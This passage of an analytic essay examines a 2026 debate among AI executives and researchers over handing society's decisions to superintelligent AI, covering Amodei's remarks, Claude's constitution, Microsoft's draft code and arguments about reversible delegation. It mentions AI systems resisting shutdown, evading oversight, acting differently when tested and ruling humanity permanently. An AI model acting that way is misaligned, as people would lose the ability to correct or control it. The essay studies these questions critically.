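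On the day Ball's essay appeared, Altman told the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit that he and Brockman both opposed a gradual handover to AI. He said that month that it was "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if they had to lose "all agency and control and voice in the future".

Meta's Alexandr Wang joined the debate on November 22, after Anthropic's AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem. He also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system 1,000 times as capable as they are in every field, according to IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026).

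Altman worried mostly that people would choose to give up control, while Wang doubted they could keep it even if they wanted to. If Wang is right, it isn't enough for executives to oppose a handover, and companies shouldn't build such a system until somebody knows how to control it. He asked the whole industry to act differently, though Meta trains its own models in a division called Superintelligence Labs.

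OpenAI came closer to a policy on November 30, when Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal addresses Wang's worry more directly than a defense of human agency does, but it would work only if the companies agreed on how to measure a step and who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

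### What Amodei has said

On November 25, Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that the other executives were reacting against a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her article draws on Amodei's public remarks and on anonymous sources. His remarks are easier to judge with their context restored:

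| When | What Amodei said | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace* | AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans" | One of several possible future economies; the AI's judgment would derive from human values |
| November 2024, in an interview | AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order humans around | Scientific research, where AI might take the professor's role and people the graduate students' |
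| February 2026, to the *New York Times* | "We really want to turn it over" | "Life-critical, safety-critical cases", once society has had time to adapt |
| February 2026, to CBS | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons | If their adversaries deploy them first |

The Straits Times quotes the November 2024 remark's words about leaders and orders without mentioning research, which makes a prediction about laboratories sound like one about society. The remark describes delegation, because a university could take back a research project from an AI professor. Most of the other examples also describe delegation.

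The economy Amodei imagines in *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to defend this way. A system that decides what everyone receives has much of a government's power, and people who live on what it gives them would find it hard to overrule. Amodei was speculating, and he didn't recommend this economy over the others. But the phrase "derived from human values" doesn't specify whose values, or what people could do if they disliked the result.

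Amodei has also said that people will often want to "stay in charge", even where AI would decide better. This is inconsistent with the view that the better decision-maker should always decide.

Amodei answered Mills's report the same day. He said it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that nobody should sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were faster. He called giving governance to AI "a terrible idea", but had mixed views on letting AI finish whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, 2026). He added that people might want to do some things themselves even where AI was better at them, according to a Chinese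 news report (凤凰网, *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI*, 2026).

His distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but it leaves out dependence. A government could delegate one task after another, each for good reasons, until its officials no longer understood enough to govern. Amodei did recognize the danger in one area, recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. He wrote that Anthropic did not expect that Claude could safely build one frontier model after another fully autonomously. He didn't say how much autonomy would be too much. Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next.

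He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talked about human control without changing their products (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). OpenAI and Meta do also sell AI that does people's work for them, though OpenAI's proposal five days later was more than a slogan.

### Anonymous accounts and Claude's constitution

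People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Axios stands by the report. The report is evidence that some people at Anthropic hold this view, but it doesn't show how many do or whether Amodei is one of them.

Evidence from outside the company is also limited. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it better than everyone dying. Parekh estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of handoverism. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published the essay, and her estimate is based on impressions rather than a survey.

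Two pieces of evidence don't depend on anonymous sources. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke of an expected "handoff" in a 2025 interview. An old Anthropic slide that came out in litigation described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is real, but its colorful wording might have been a joke, and a few words on a slide don't establish company policy.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 supports the second claim. In it, Anthropic gives the highest priority to safety, which includes not resisting people's legitimate efforts to correct or stop the model. Anthropic also warns against giving AI irrevocable, high-stakes power and wants to avoid doing so for now.

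"For now" matters because Anthropic expects to give AI more autonomy as trust grows. The constitution therefore rules out a handover today but leaves open a later one, which is consistent with both Amodei's denial and the views Mills's sources described.

### Musk's pets and Suleyman's off switch

Musk has predicted for more than a decade that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors". According to Parekh, Musk feared this outcome in 2015 but had accepted it by 2026. He has backed technology that connects brains to computers so that people might keep up. He also endorsed Wang's warning against a handover.

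Musk may dislike the outcome he predicts but be resigned to it. A pet can't choose its owner and has no remedy if the owner stops caring, even though many pets live comfortably. Musk doesn't accept that position in his own companies, where he has sought enough votes to keep shareholders from taking control of his robots from him.

Suleyman agreed with Amodei about the slogans and said that enforceable rules mattered more than guessing when superintelligence would arrive. Microsoft was drafting a code that would forbid its AI systems from resisting shutdown, pursuing unauthorized goals, avoiding oversight, or behaving differently when they detected a test. Outsiders could check some of this by trying to shut a model down, so the code would be more useful than a general promise of human control. But it would protect people from dependence only if they could manage without the system after shutting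 it down.

### If AI decides better

The main argument for handing decisions to AI is that once AI makes better decisions than people, keeping people in charge leads to avoidable deaths. Supporters often use the example of self-driving cars. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars could prevent three-quarters of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 30,000 avoidable deaths. On this argument, the principle that a human should be in control does not justify those deaths.

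This is a strong argument for letting AI drive, because nearly everyone agrees on what better driving is and anyone can count the deaths. But when a city is deciding whether to close its center to cars, an AI system might predict the effects on pollution, shops and travel times better than any planner, and residents would still disagree about how much a quiet street is worth. Somebody would have to choose whose preferences count for more.

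Some decisions are also too rare to test an AI system on. A country can compare the outcomes of millions of car journeys, but wars are too infrequent to test a system's judgment about when to start one. People could read the system's reasons instead, but if it were far more intelligent than them, they might be unable to tell good reasons from merely persuasive ones. Asking a second AI system would help only if they already had grounds to trust it.

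Alexander would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, but only if "we" had first determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. He has a point that human rulers have set a low standard, with wars and famines that a wiser ruler would have avoided. But Teslo doubts that anyone could establish such a system's benevolence, and asks where most of humanity would give its consent. A few hundred researchers might satisfy themselves that the AI was aligned without asking the billions of other people affected.

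Consent matters less if people can withdraw it. If AI saves more lives than human decision-makers, that is a reason to delegate to it for as long as it does better, and people can renew the arrangement every year. Making the arrangement permanent saves more lives only if people would otherwise take back control by mistake. For example, a public frightened by one horrifying crash could ban self-driving cars that were saving thousands of people. But to justify never letting people take back control, somebody would have to know today that the AI will be right in every future disagreement with the people it governs.

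That is even harder to know if the AI builds its own successors. Suppose each new generation has a 1% chance of departing from what people wanted, independently of the others. After 50 generations, the chance that at least one has done so is about 40%. People who handed over authority because they had tested and trusted the first system would also have handed it to later systems they had never seen.

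Keeping delegation reversible takes work. The hospital could train a few doctors to allocate beds and run without the system for a week each year. Some decisions that week would probably be worse, but the director would find out whether the staff could still do the job before an emergency required it.

### Who sets the AI's goals

An AI that makes decisions for society has to pursue some goal, and it gets its goals from training. Alexander suggests telling a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. Its judgment would depend on the examples, instructions and rewards a company had chosen. The company might not fully succeed in giving the AI the goals it intended, but only the company would have had the chance to try.

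If society hands its decisions to an AI system, the people who trained the system still have power over those decisions. If the company can still retrain it, the company controls it. If nobody can retrain it, everyone lives under the choices the company made when training it, and nobody can correct them.

Claude's constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say when those responsible for Claude disagree about safety. Anthropic says it has this role because existing law and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it is especially wise. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This is a useful safeguard against a rogue executive, but the company could remove it in the next round of training.

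Suleyman's code leaves the same gap, since a rule against unauthorized goals requires somebody to authorize them. The AI researcher Gary Marcus supports democratic oversight but points out that ordinary people have little say in which potentially dangerous products companies release. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) goes further, arguing that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would if given the chance. The first claim is true of every frontier company, but the second is a guess, and plenty of people might vote for cheaper medicine and less work.

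Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI and that no single body should decide how far automation goes. To apply this to Claude's goals, Anthropic would have to let somebody outside the company reject changes to the constitution, check that the training matched the text, and order a shutdown. Its 2023 public consultation gave outsiders none of these powers.
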